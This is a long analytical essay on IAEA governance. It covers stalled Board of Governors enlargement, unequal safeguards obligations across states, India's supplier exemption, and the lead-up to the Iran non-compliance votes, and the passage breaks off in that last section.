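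China's seat caused no such trouble. In June 1984 the Board agreed to the extra designated seat "unanimously and even without any discussion". China took a designated seat that year, five years before the amendment came into force. The old formula probably allowed this because if China displaced India, for example, from the top nine, India would keep a seat as the most advanced state in its own area, and the Board would gain a member.

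The comparison with the 1977 proposal is a little unfair, because China wanted one seat while the proposal's sponsors had wanted five, and few could doubt that a nuclear-weapon state belonged among the members most advanced in nuclear technology. Canada then questioned whether members should reopen the issue of elected seats so soon after adding a designated one. This must have looked like a double standard to states that had been waiting seven years.

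### Spain's automatic formula

In 1982, Spain tried to end the bargaining by proposing a Board that would grow automatically with the agency's membership. The Board would agree on a divisor and divide the number of members in each area by it to set the number of elected seats. There would be the same number of designated seats, plus one. These would go to the states with the greatest nuclear generating capacity at the end of the previous year, a figure the agency could check. Spain expected 20 states to qualify in 1983 and 23 by 1987, and a Board of roughly 43 members.

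The formula would have kept the proportion of members on the Board almost constant, but it would also have made the Board very large. With a divisor of 5.5, an agency of 110 members would have had a Board of 41, and today's 180 members would have one of about 66.

The plan failed because few governments outside Western Europe expected to gain much from it. It offered many designated seats, but the developing countries' complaint was about elected ones, so they largely ignored it and kept pressing the 1977 proposal. By 1985 Spain had dropped automatic growth and proposed a fixed Board of 44, with 20 designated members, seven of them from Western Europe. Chile objected that Latin America's relative weight would fall, and Indonesia objected that its own area would gain nothing. The Soviet Union saw no justification for such "radical measures".

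Italy and several other West European states tried again in 1986, proposing 17 designated and 27 elected seats, but failed. In 1994, according to the IAEA's record of the debate, Russia told the Board that enlarging it in proportion to the Agency's membership would be wrong and that 35 seats was the optimum.

### The case for a small Board

Defenders of the present size argue that the Board is an executive body and must be able to act quickly. In 1987 the United States warned that a Board of 44 would cost more, be harder to schedule, put more pressure on its chair, and might turn into a second legislature at the General Conference's expense. Japan said in 1995 that experience had shown that decision-making bodies become less effective as they grow. Britain said at the same meeting that it was perhaps outdated to think a third of the members had to sit on the Board for all to be properly represented,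 and that the agency could involve the others in different ways. The agency had already done a little of this in 1988, when the Board opened its budget and technical assistance committees to states not on the Board, without any amendment.

Switzerland went furthest in arguing for a small Board. It wanted to cut the Board to between 15 and 20 members, as few of them designated as possible, and to move much of the work into committees open to more states, according to the IAEA's record of the 1995 debate. Supporting a small Board therefore does not require supporting semi-permanent seats.

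Supporters of enlargement replied that a more representative Board would work better. Nigeria thought members would accept such a Board's decisions more readily, and Spain said that the quality of governors mattered more than their number.

Neither side produced measurements, but the Board's history provides some evidence. The Board grew by more than a third in 1973, from 25 to 34 members, and two decades later Russia and Japan were praising it as effective. The 1999 amendment would enlarge it by less than a quarter, to 43. There must be some size at which the Board becomes unwieldy, but defenders of its current size have not shown that 43 members would be too many.

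### The amendment of 1999

The 1999 amendment grew out of a package that the Board's chairman, Peter Walker, put together in 1997. The package would have added six seats, set guidelines for choosing designated members, and established a list placing every member state in an area. The African Group and Morocco responded with counterproposals, and the package failed. Japan offered a new text in 1998, and talks continued until the eve of the 1999 Conference.

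A week before the final vote, the Board's remaining dispute was over one floating seat that six area groups wanted to share. South Africa's governor said it would be a pity to get bogged down over a sixth of a seat. Australia's governor noted that no group was offering to give up its sixth, according to the IAEA's record of the meeting. The European Union had originally wanted no enlargement, but by then it was willing to accept six new seats, and more only on strict conditions.

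On 1 October 1999 the Conference approved a Board of 43, with 18 designated and 25 elected members. The table shows the distribution in Morocco's draft of 24 September, which had the same totals. The table divides each floating seat equally among the areas that can compete for it.

| Area | Seats now | Seats in the draft | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Latin America | 6 | 6½ | +½ |
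| Western Europe | 8 | 8⅔ | +⅔ |
| Eastern Europe | 4 | 6⅙ | +2⅙ |
| Africa | 5⅓ | 7 | +1⅔ |
| Middle East and South Asia | 3⅔ | 5⅔ | +2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | 2⅔ | 3 | +⅓ |
| Far East | 3⅓ | 4 | +⅔ |

No area loses a seat under the amendment, which helps explain why the Conference could agree to it. But five of the eight new seats are for designated members, so their share of the Board would rise from 37% to 42%. The 25 elected seats would be shared among 162 states, so each would serve about one year in six and a half, compared with one in seven and a half now, a small improvement after more than twenty years of negotiation.

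The amendment also has a condition that no earlier one had. Besides the usual acceptances, it requires the Board to adopt, and the Conference to confirm, a list assigning every member state to one of the eight areas. Each vote needs a 90% majority of those present and voting. If all 35 Board members vote, any four can defeat the list. In the Conference, if all 153 states that attended in 2025 voted, sixteen could. The designated members therefore do have the power to block at this stage, but so do any four elected members, so the condition protects almost every minority and not just the privileged designated members.

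### Why the target moves away

By June 2025, 68 of the required 120 states had accepted the amendment, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). The threshold was 96 in 2007 and has risen because it is two-thirds of a growing membership, which had reached 180 by September 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions*.

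If the agency has *N* members and *A* of them have accepted, the shortfall is 2*N*/3 − *A* acceptances. It falls by 1 when an existing member accepts. When a country joins, the shortfall rises by 2/3 if the country does not accept and falls by 1/3 if it accepts at once. New members therefore bring the amendment closer only if more than two-thirds of them accept it.

They have not done so, and existing members have not made up the difference. Going by the dates in the IAEA's list, 47 states had accepted by August 2007, leaving a shortfall of 49. By June 2025, another 21 had accepted, but the shortfall had grown to 52.

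Membership growth has raised the number of acceptances the amendment needs, but the amendment would have fallen short even without it. The Board's tables in September 1999 listed 128 members, so about 86 acceptances would have been enough then, well above the 68 received so far. Forty-one states accepted in the first five years or so, and only 27 in the two decades since.

The 2026 General Conference did not end the deadlock, and the amendment was still not in force when Mayhew's study appeared that September. The Director General has reported on acceptances in odd-numbered years since 2007, so the next official count is probably due in 2027. The amendment will need 121 acceptances once the Maldives, whose application came before the Conference in 2025, becomes the 181st member.

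In 2026, delegates failed to agree on any of the five traditional resolutions that guide the secretariat's work, according to Russia's mission in Vienna (RIA Novosti, 2026). Those resolutions cover matters such as safeguards and nuclear safety rather than the allocation of seats, but the failure to agree on routine business makes 90% support for a list of areas seem unlikely.

### States without an area

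The list matters most to states without an area, because it would assign each of them to one and so give them the right to stand for election. The Statute bases the agency on "the sovereign equality of all its members" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Yet the secretariat does not assign states to groups, and no group has to accept an applicant. Groups have a reason to refuse, because a new member would make existing members wait longer for a seat.

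Kazakhstan complained in 2021 that it had been trying to join a group for thirty years. In 2023 it circulated a list of 17 arealess States, and the General Conference voted 99 to two, with 16 abstentions, to adopt a resolution urging the groups to show "appropriate flexibility". The resolution also endorsed a Group of Friends of Arealess States but could not oblige any group to admit a new member.

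The Friends suggested in 2024 that a group that didn't answer an application should give one nomination, one time only, to a State with no area. They also proposed an area for each of the 17 such States, placing seven in South East Asia and the Pacific. Neither proposal made much progress.

Kazakhstan made more progress by threatening to contest an election. Before the 2025 Conference it announced that it would run for the Far East's elected seat against the Philippines, whose turn it was. After intensive talks, the Far East group agreed to admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless a member objected before the Board's November meeting. The Philippines kept its seat, and Kazakhstan joined the group. The restoration of sovereign equality was on the Board's agenda in March 2026, according to Nuclear Street's *Press Arrangements for IAEA Board of Governors Meeting, 2-6 March 2026* (2026). Twelve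 states still belonged to no area group that September.

Israel is the hardest of these cases. The 1997 package would have assigned states to areas by geographic proximity, which would have put Israel in the Middle East and South Asia. In 1998 Kuwait wrote on behalf of the Arab Group that the Group could accept any solution that kept Israel out of that area until a comprehensive peace. Slovenia's 1999 compromise met this concern by raising the Conference's threshold for approving the list from two-thirds to 90%. It also required consensus within any affected area before a later change.

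The Friends proposed to put Israel in Western Europe instead. That would satisfy the Arab condition, but the West European group would have to agree. When Mayhew asked governments whether a draft list existed, some answered that even having one would be too sensitive, while others said there were several drafts.

### Explaining the deadlock

The advanced states' desire to protect their seats explains fairly well why the Board's composition was hard to change before 1999, when the United States, Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union all resisted enlargement at one time or another, but it explains the years since much less well. The table compares acceptances in June 2025 among several overlapping groups of states.

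| Group | States | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Designated members, 2025–26 | 13 | 8 |
| All other IAEA members | 167 | 60 |
| European Union members | 27 | 27 |
| Arealess States for which the Friends proposed places | 17 | 4 |
| Sponsors of the 1977 proposal | 5 | 2 |

Designated members have accepted the amendment at a much higher rate than other states. Every EU country has accepted it, although the EU had been reluctant to enlarge the Board. Among the designated members, Australia, China, India, Russia and the United States have not. Even if all five did, the amendment would still be 47 acceptances short. In 2019 the United States defended the 1999 resolution as the proper way to change the Board, but it has not accepted the amendment.

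Many of the states that have not accepted the amendment would benefit from it. Only eight African countries have accepted it, although Africa would gain more than a seat and a half. Egypt, Nigeria and Bangladesh, which sponsored the 1977 proposal, have not accepted it.

Rivalry among area groups explains much of the delay before 1999, as the quarrel over a sixth of a seat suggests, but it cannot explain why governments have been slow to accept the numbers the groups settled that October. The dispute over Israel could still defeat the list, since the agency's Arab members, about twenty states, could block it in the Conference. But the dispute does not explain the missing acceptances well, because Israel accepted in 2014 and Algeria, Libya, Morocco and Tunisia have accepted too. Some governments may see no point in accepting an amendment that the list will delay anyway, but most of the others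 that have not accepted have no stake in the dispute. Fear of an unwieldy Board also explains little after 1999, since the EU members that shared it have all accepted.

Indifference fits the record since 1999 best. On the day the Conference approved the Board amendment, it also approved one that would let the agency budget for two years at a time. That amendment has nothing to do with Board seats or Israel, yet it too was still on the Conference's agenda in 2025, according to the IAEA's *Amendement de l'article XIV.A du Statut* (2025). Accepting an amendment takes legal work at home, and a government that can expect only a slightly better chance of an occasional seat has little reason to hurry. The advanced states' earlier resistance still matters, because it helped produce an amendment that offers ordinary members so little.

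Some states now doubt that the amendment is worth having. Iran has complained about the Board's quasi-permanent members since 2015, and argues that they put the General Conference beneath a Board on which most states can never sit. Britain replied that the Board was the agency's highest policy-making body. Iran has an obvious motive, since the Board judges its nuclear programme, and it exaggerates how many states are excluded, because any state with an area group can stand for election. Most arealess States and their Friends want to bring the 1999 amendment into force, but Iran wants to redesign the Board. Iran has not accepted the amendment, and its complaint would still apply if every other state did, because the Board would then have eighteen designated members instead of thirteen.

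## Unequal obligation: which states must accept inspection

The Board can find a state in breach only of an agreement that the state has signed, and these agreements vary widely. Egypt must declare all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The United States provides a list of civilian facilities from which the agency chooses where to inspect, and it can remove facilities from that list. Israel's only agreement covers a small research reactor and excludes the one at Dimona, which is widely thought to have made plutonium for weapons. Even if all 180 members sat on the Board, they would still judge these three states by different rules.

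### Four kinds of agreement

| Agreement | States, end of 2024 | What the state declares | What inspectors may see | What the state may take out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive safeguards (INFCIRC/153) | 182 | All nuclear material in peaceful use, and the design of the facilities that handle it | Declared facilities; other places only by special inspection | Material for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine fuel |
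| Item-specific (INFCIRC/66) | 3 | The facilities, material and equipment named in the agreement | Those items only | Usually nothing while an item remains usable |
| Voluntary offer | 5 | A list of civilian facilities, and the material in those the agency selects | The selected facilities | Facilities and material, on notice to the agency |
| Additional Protocol, on top of any of the above | 143 | Uranium mines, fuel-cycle research, buildings at nuclear sites, and the making and export of key equipment | Those places too, often at 24 hours' notice | Nothing, though it can shield secrets during a visit |

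Each code is the number of the IAEA circular that sets out that model. The entry for the Additional Protocol describes the full version, which non-nuclear-weapon states sign.

Under a comprehensive agreement, a state begins with a report on all its nuclear material. Inspectors check the report and from then on compare the state's accounts with what they can count, weigh and sample. Full accounting starts only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. A tutorial by NTI, an American nuclear security non-profit, distinguishes routine inspections, ad hoc inspections (which check the first report and later changes to it) and special inspections (for when the agency thinks a state's information is inadequate). Special inspections can reach undeclared places, but the agency has hardly ever asked for one. North Korea refused the best-known request, in 1993.

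INFCIRC/153 also caps routine inspections. For a plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5%, the yearly maximum is 30 × √*E* inspector-days or 450, whichever is larger. *E* is the larger of the plant's inventory and annual throughput, measured in "effective kilograms" (a kilogram of plutonium counts as one). A plant with 400 kilograms of plutonium can receive up to 600 inspector-days a year, and one with 1,600 kilograms up to 1,200. The maximum for a reactor is 50 inspector-days a year.

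No state has ever used the provision for withdrawing submarine fuel from inspection, but Australia may be the first to need it. An agreement that took effect in January 2025 allows Britain and the United States to transfer naval reactor equipment and nuclear material to Australia, according to the *Hiroshima Report 2026* (Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, 2026). Australia is still negotiating with the IAEA over how to verify material that will spend decades inside a submarine. China has harshly criticised the plan as damaging to non-proliferation.

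Some comprehensive agreements involve almost no inspection. States with little or no nuclear material can add a small quantities protocol, and the original 1974 version suspends most of the checks, including the initial report. The Board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness and tightened the text, but each state had to agree to the change. According to the IAEA, Saudi Arabia kept the old version until 2024. Fifteen states still had it at the end of that year, and the IAEA no longer draws any conclusion about them.

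The Additional Protocol was a response to a failure of comprehensive safeguards. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, which had a comprehensive agreement, had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The Board approved a model protocol in 1997. The protocol is optional, but the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) says that without it the agency can't give credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material or activities. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* calls the combination of a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol the current "gold standard", which 73% of the world's non-nuclear-armed states had reached by the end of 2024.

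Item-specific agreements are older than the NPT. They usually accompanied the sale of a reactor or fuel that the supplier wanted kept out of a weapons programme. Today the agency applies them in India, Israel and Pakistan. They are narrow, but stricter than comprehensive safeguards in one respect, because they forbid any military use of the items they cover, so Pakistan could not put fuel from a safeguarded reactor into a submarine.

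Under a voluntary offer, the agency verifies only that material in facilities it has selected stays in peaceful use or leaves as the agreement allows. Its selection of facilities has little to do with suspicion of the host state. The IAEA says it considers whether inspection would satisfy another of the state's agreements, whether inspectors would gain experience with new methods or equipment, and whether checking material before export would save effort in the receiving country.

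### How much the agency inspects, and where

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 190 states, according to its own figures. Only ten facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states had been selected for inspection, the same number as a year earlier, according to a table in the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *IAEA 2024年版保障措置声明* (2026). That is less than 1% of the 1,300, although those five states have more than half of the world's nuclear power reactors.

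The five nuclear-weapon states have offered far more facilities for inspection than the agency has chosen to inspect. The American list alone has included more than 200. Britain and the United States offered nearly all their civilian plants, while France, Russia and China offered narrower lists. So the agency inspects few facilities in the United States partly because it chooses to, on a tight budget, but in China also because few are on offer.

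Nuclear-weapon states can also withdraw material from safeguards. For 2023 the IAEA reported no withdrawals from the facilities it had selected in France, Russia and Britain. It gave no such assurance for China or the United States, which implies that some material was withdrawn there. That material need not have gone into weapons, since moving fuel to a facility the agency hasn't selected also counts as a withdrawal. But a non-nuclear-weapon state that moved fuel to another civilian plant would have to account for it there.

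The agency's conclusions also vary by state. Of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, 75 received the "broader conclusion" for 2024, which means the agency found that all their nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61 others, and for 31 states without a protocol, the agency could conclude this only about the material they had declared.

All this cost about €190 million in 2023, of which €28 million came from voluntary contributions. Inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field that year, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That averages roughly €13,600 per field day, although much of the money pays for work in Vienna. The scale has changed little since. In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 191 states, with almost 1,400 cameras and more than 24,000 seals, according to a video reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards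 symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

### How the voluntary offers arose

The first loud complaints about unequal inspection came from American allies. During the NPT negotiations in the 1960s, West Germany, Italy and Japan were building nuclear industries that they hoped would export. They feared that inspectors would interrupt production and pass industrial secrets to competitors, while British, French and American firms would face neither problem. West Germany and Italy also objected that France, a fellow member of the European nuclear community Euratom, would escape the treaty's inspections. Konrad Adenauer, the former West German chancellor, called the treaty "a Morgenthau Plan squared", after the wartime American proposal to strip Germany of its industry.

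President Johnson answered on 2 December 1967 that the United States was not asking any country to accept safeguards that it was unwilling to accept itself. He offered to let the agency inspect all American nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance", once safeguards applied under the treaty. Britain made a similar offer two days later. The British agreement took effect in 1978 and the American one in 1980, and France, the Soviet Union and China followed over the next decade.

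Johnson's offer was meant to share the burden of inspection, not to find out whether the United States had nuclear weapons. The offers have largely failed to share that burden, because an American utility whose reactor is on the list but never selected faces almost none of the inspections that a Japanese utility does. They may still have worked as diplomacy, since West Germany, Italy and Japan had all ratified the treaty by 1976, before any of the offers came into force.

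The allies also won limits on inspection for everyone. The treaty's preamble refers to safeguarding material at "certain strategic points", and West Germany and Japan pressed hard for predictable, limited inspections in the negotiations that produced the ceilings in INFCIRC/153. Developing countries that joined later benefited from terms that industrial exporters had negotiated.

Some of these allies still complain, though more about disarmament than trade. A working paper published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs notes that non-nuclear-weapon states show their good faith through detailed, binding safeguards, while no specific mechanism requires nuclear-weapon states to show theirs. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative, a group of twelve states that includes Germany and Japan, told the 2026 review conference that progress was inadequate, above all on disarmament.

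### What the Non-Aligned Movement asks for

The Movement's most detailed recent statements on inspection are two working papers for the 2026 review conference, *Safeguards* (2025) and *Verification* (2025), both by the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties. The group consists of the Movement members that have joined the NPT, so India and Pakistan had no part in either paper.

The group wants comprehensive safeguards everywhere. It says states outside the treaty should join without preconditions, as non-nuclear-weapon states, and open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. The chair's summary of the 2024 preparatory meeting, published by the United Nations (2024), attributes the same call to the treaty's parties in general. The group also wants the five nuclear-weapon states to accept "full-scope safeguards" under a new agreement with the IAEA. It intends these safeguards to check that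 the five do not help others get nuclear weapons, to provide baseline figures for disarmament while stopping further diversion to weapons, and to enforce a ban on nuclear exports to states outside the treaty.

The group also asks the five to declare all their weapons-grade material to the agency and to place it under international supervision as soon as practical. A standing committee would monitor their disarmament.

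The group wants no new duties for its own members. It says that states which have already renounced nuclear weapons should not lose rights through additional measures, and that voluntary steps must not become legal obligations. It made the same point in 2024, when a speaker warned that the agency would exceed its powers and jeopardise its credibility if it tried to turn voluntary steps into legal obligations (United Nations). It wants non-proliferation and disarmament to proceed in parallel. Its members also complain about leaks of confidential safeguards information and restrictions on nuclear exports to states that already accept full inspection.

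The papers don't make clear whether the "full-scope safeguards" the group demands in the five nuclear-weapon states would cover weapons plants. Comprehensive safeguards agreements cover only peaceful activities. If the five signed the same text as Egypt, burdens would be more equal, but inspectors would see every power reactor and no weapons plant, and would learn nothing about the stockpiles for which the group wants baseline figures. If "all their nuclear facilities" includes the weapons plants, the safeguards would verify disarmament, but no state has ever accepted such inspections while keeping its weapons.

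The Movement is also less united than its papers suggest. Its demand that states outside the treaty disarm and join it applies to India and Pakistan, two of its own members. Members are divided over the Additional Protocol too. Based on the tables in the IAEA's statement, about two-thirds of them had a protocol in force at the end of 2023, including Cuba, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam. Egypt has long refused to accept one as long as Israel stays outside the treaty. Iran applied its protocol provisionally from January 2016 and stopped in February 2021.

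The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in the opposite direction. In 2009 it gave up enrichment and reprocessing in return for American nuclear cooperation. *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* (Rasheed, 2026) reports that the country has now received the broader conclusion for a fourth year. The holdouts also include two states outside the Non-Aligned Movement, Argentina and Brazil, neither of which had an additional protocol at the end of 2023.

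### Does inspection hurt the states that accept it?

Nobody disputes that the rules differ. The complaint is that the difference harms the inspected states, that the purpose of inspection does not require it, and that states which gave up nuclear weapons owe nothing further until the five recognized nuclear-weapon states disarm.

The commercial harm that West Germany and Japan feared mostly did not happen. West Germany sold reactors to Argentina and Brazil in the 1970s and set up the enrichment company Urenco with Britain and the Netherlands. Japan developed one of the world's largest nuclear industries with inspectors present throughout. It is hard to find a market that either country lost because of inspections, though both might have done even better without them.

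Safeguards still impose smaller burdens. A state must keep accounts to the agency's standards, host inspectors and trust them with sensitive information, which is harder for a country with one research reactor and a handful of officials than for Germany. The Additional Protocol can reduce some of this work. Once the agency has drawn the broader conclusion, it can introduce "integrated safeguards", which adjust how often and how intensively inspectors check declared facilities. Seventy states had these for all or part of 2023. A government that refuses the protocol as an extra burden may therefore be accepting some routine inspections it could have avoided.

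The remaining harm is to status and security. Egypt has opened its nuclear programme to inspection while Israel has not, and reducing inspector-days will not make up for that in the eyes of the Egyptian government. Whatever one thinks of Iran's conduct, its enrichment plants were under IAEA safeguards when Israel and the United States attacked them in June 2025, and Israel has never opened its own facilities at Dimona to the agency.

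### Would inspecting a nuclear-weapon state verify anything?

Defenders of the present rules say that full inspection of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states would be pointless. Safeguards exist to detect the diversion of material to weapons, but the United States already has thousands of warheads and may lawfully make more. Accounting for every fuel rod at a power station in Ohio would therefore verify nothing about American weapons. Inspectors' time, they argue, is better spent looking for hidden weapons programmes in states that have promised not to have them.

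This describes current law correctly, but it would stop being true once a nuclear-weapon state accepted a limit on its fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium from which weapons are made. Governments have discussed a treaty to ban new production of this material for weapons since the 1990s. Under such a treaty, inspectors at an enrichment or reprocessing plant in a nuclear-weapon state would be checking whether the state was keeping its commitment. France, Russia, Britain and the United States have already announced that they no longer produce fissile material for weapons, but no international inspector can confirm it.

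Inspection in China might be useful even without a treaty. China is enlarging its nuclear arsenal while building fast reactors and reprocessing plants that it describes as civilian but that can yield plutonium suitable for weapons. It used to report its civilian plutonium stock to the IAEA each year, but it stopped after the 2016 figure. Full safeguards on these facilities would show whether their plutonium stayed in civilian use, which other governments want to know.

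This argument supports less than the Movement asks for. A ban on new production would require inspectors mainly at enrichment and reprocessing plants. Ordinary power reactors matter much less, because their spent fuel cannot be used in a weapon until somebody reprocesses it. The only good reason to inspect every American power reactor is the one Johnson gave, that no country should have to accept inspections that others refuse.

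Baseline figures for disarmament would be harder still to establish. In 2012 the US Department of Energy published an account of all the plutonium the government had made or acquired since 1944, and its records were off by about 2.4 tonnes. Most of the gap probably comes from poor measurement and material stuck in pipes or lost in waste. But the IAEA counts eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a possible bomb, so 2.4 tonnes is enough for 300. Inspectors who arrived only when disarmament was nearly complete would have to reconstruct decades of production from such records. That is a fair argument for starting inspections early, as the Movement wants, though the gap also suggests that early inspections could provide only limited certainty.

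Doubling the safeguards effort would cost roughly another €190 million a year, a small sum compared with what any of the five spends on nuclear weapons. A stronger objection than the cost itself is that members have been reluctant to pay for growth, so inspections in France might replace inspections somewhere more worrying. That objection would mostly disappear if the five paid for their own inspections.

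### Is the Additional Protocol a new duty?

The Movement is right that the protocol is voluntary. The NPT requires an agreement with the IAEA, and a comprehensive agreement satisfies that requirement. In a June 2025 statement reproduced by Polit-X (2025), the EU called protocols "indispensable" for credible assurance about undeclared material, but they don't bind states that haven't signed them.

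It is less clear that the protocol adds to what these states have promised. They have already promised not to make nuclear weapons anywhere, openly or in secret, and the comprehensive agreement already entitles the agency to check that a state's declaration is complete. The protocol gives inspectors better means of checking the same promise. So a state that rejects the protocol is refusing more intrusion, which a government may reasonably mind, but it is not really refusing a further sacrifice beyond forgoing nuclear weapons.

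The Movement's wish to link the two issues is a sensible bargaining position, since non-nuclear-weapon states have few other ways to press the five on disarmament. But it has a drawback for the Movement's own members. If Saudi Arabia has no protocol, for example, its neighbours have less assurance about it, while the United States loses comparatively little.

All five nuclear-weapon states have protocols in force, but the terms are not equal to those for other states. According to the IAEA, the purpose of these protocols is to find information, such as export records, that could strengthen its conclusions about other states. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace likens India's protocol to China's and Russia's in that it provides for information and protects secrets but does not provide for complementary access, the short-notice visits to extra locations that make the full protocol intrusive.

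### Israel outside the treaty

The argument that inspecting an acknowledged nuclear-weapon state verifies nothing does not apply to Israel, which neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Full safeguards there would reveal a great deal, which is presumably why Israel does not want them. Like India, Israel could join the NPT only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so when Arab states call for it to join, they are calling for it to disarm.

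In 2009 the IAEA General Conference passed a resolution, by 49 votes to 45, that called on Israel to join the treaty and place all its facilities under comprehensive safeguards. A similar text failed by 51 to 46 in 2010, and later attempts failed too. A broader resolution on the whole region has passed more easily, and the Conference adopted it again in September 2025, according to a document list by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). An IAEA background paper for the United Nations (2025) conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction also covers the General Conference's calls on Israel.

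Israel answers that recognition, peace and regional security talks must come before any zone free of such weapons, and it points out that Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all broke safeguards obligations while party to the treaty. Arab governments reply that this order lets Israel postpone inspection indefinitely. Both points have some merit. The record of cheating shows that treaty membership alone would not make Israel safe, but it is not a reason to keep Israel's civilian research closed to inspectors as well.

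Israel has broken no legal promise by staying out of the NPT, since a state cannot violate a treaty it never joined. But staying out has restricted its access to nuclear trade. From 1992 the main exporters refused nuclear sales to any state without comprehensive safeguards, apart from the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, and Israel has no nuclear power stations. States outside the five had to accept the NPT's duties to get the trade, until the exporters exempted India in 2008.

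### India's exemption

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting states responded by setting up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees common rules for nuclear sales. Its 1992 rule on comprehensive safeguards shut India out of most of the market. By the 2000s India was short of uranium, and the United States wanted a closer partnership with it.

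Under a plan agreed with Washington, India separated its civilian nuclear programme from the rest. It would place 14 of its 22 power reactors, some still under construction, under safeguards by 2014. Older agreements already covered six of the 14, so the plan added eight. India chose which reactors counted as civilian, and it remained free to use the eight power reactors it left out, along with its fast breeder programme, for any purpose.

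The IAEA Board, on which India held a designated seat, approved the safeguards agreement without a vote on 1 August 2008. On 6 September the 45 members of the Suppliers Group exempted India from the 1992 rule. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand withheld their agreement until the last days. India repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons and agreed to sign an Additional Protocol, which came into force in 2014.

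India's duties now fall between those of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states and those of everyone else. Once India lists a reactor for inspection, safeguards end only when India and the agency agree that it is no longer usable for nuclear work, whereas the United States can withdraw a facility by giving notice. In that respect India accepted a stricter rule than any of the five. It still accepted far fewer obligations than Brazil or Egypt, which renounced nuclear weapons altogether, and it gained access to much the same nuclear trade.

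Supporters said that eight more reactors under inspection were better than none, and that a country of over a billion people would never disarm to buy fuel. Critics answered that imported and domestic uranium are interchangeable. If India mines *D* tonnes a year and its civilian reactors need *C*, it has *D* − *C* left for weapons, but if imports meet the civilian need, it can use all *D* tonnes for weapons.

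The arithmetic is sound, but the effect on India's arsenal is hard to see. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads in early 2008 and about 180 in January 2025. Pakistan received no exemption, and its arsenal grew from about 60 to about 170. The comparison is rough, since Pakistan builds partly in response to India. Still, if imported fuel had greatly accelerated Indian production, the gap would probably be wider by now.

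The damage to the principle is easier to establish. In 1995 the NPT's parties agreed that new supply arrangements should require comprehensive safeguards and a binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons. In its 2025 papers the Movement still demands this "without exception", plainly referring to India. Yet the Suppliers Group works by consensus, so any member could have blocked the exemption. Belarus and South Africa belonged to both the Group and the Movement, and neither blocked it.

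The exemption also undermines the simplest defence of unequal duties, which is that the NPT fixed two classes of state in 1968 and everyone who joined knew the terms. India belonged to neither class, and it got its own terms four decades later because powerful governments wanted closer relations with it and access to its market, and judged its export record to be good. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and was refused. Its scientist A.Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and this counted heavily against it.

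## Who decides non-compliance: the Iran votes of 2005 and 2006

Iran has the safeguards duties of an ordinary non-nuclear-weapon state. In September 2005 the Board voted that Iran had broken them, and in February 2006 it voted to report the matter to the UN Security Council. Seven of the 35 governments voting in September had never accepted comprehensive safeguards themselves: the five nuclear-weapon states, India and Pakistan. The Board treats its roll calls as confidential, but how each government voted soon became public both times, so anyone can check how much the designated seats mattered.

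### Two routes to the Security Council

A non-compliance finding is a Board decision under Article XII.C of the Statute that a state has broken its safeguards obligations. In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Goldschmidt (2009), who headed the agency's safeguards department until 2005, divides the procedure into five steps: the inspectors' report, its transmission to the Board, the finding itself, the call for a remedy and the report to the Security Council.

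The Board can take the last three steps together or one at a time. The Statute uses "shall" throughout, but it sets no deadline and never defines non-compliance. Findlay (2016), in *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, writes that members have not even tried to agree on a definition. The secretariat's glossary counts any violation of a safeguards agreement as non-compliance. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, reserves the term for a breach serious enough to defeat the purpose of the agreement, because sending a lesser breach to the Security Council would make little sense.

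Article III.B.4 provides a second route to the Security Council. The agency must notify the Council whenever its work raises a question within the Council's competence, which in practice means one that bears on international peace and security. This applies even if the state has not broken any rule.

Under a third text, Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement (quoted in ASIL's *Iran's Resumption of its Nuclear Program*), the Board "may" make an Article XII.C report if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. The Statute, by contrast, obliges the Board to report non-compliance. Much of the legal quarrel over Iran comes from this mismatch.

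### From the disclosures to the vote

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. In 2003 inspectors found that Iran had been importing, processing and experimenting with uranium for years without telling the agency. According to Goldschmidt, the experiments involved about 400 kilograms each of uranium tetrafluoride and uranium dioxide, 30 kilograms of uranium metal, and 1.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich.

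On 10 November 2003 the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that Iran had breached its "obligation to comply" with its safeguards agreement. He added that the agency had so far seen no evidence of a link to a weapons programme. The same day, Iran told the agency that it would suspend enrichment and sign an Additional Protocol, as it had agreed in October with the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany. The ministers had indicated that the Board could then settle the matter itself. In November the Board deplored the breaches but made no finding of non-compliance.

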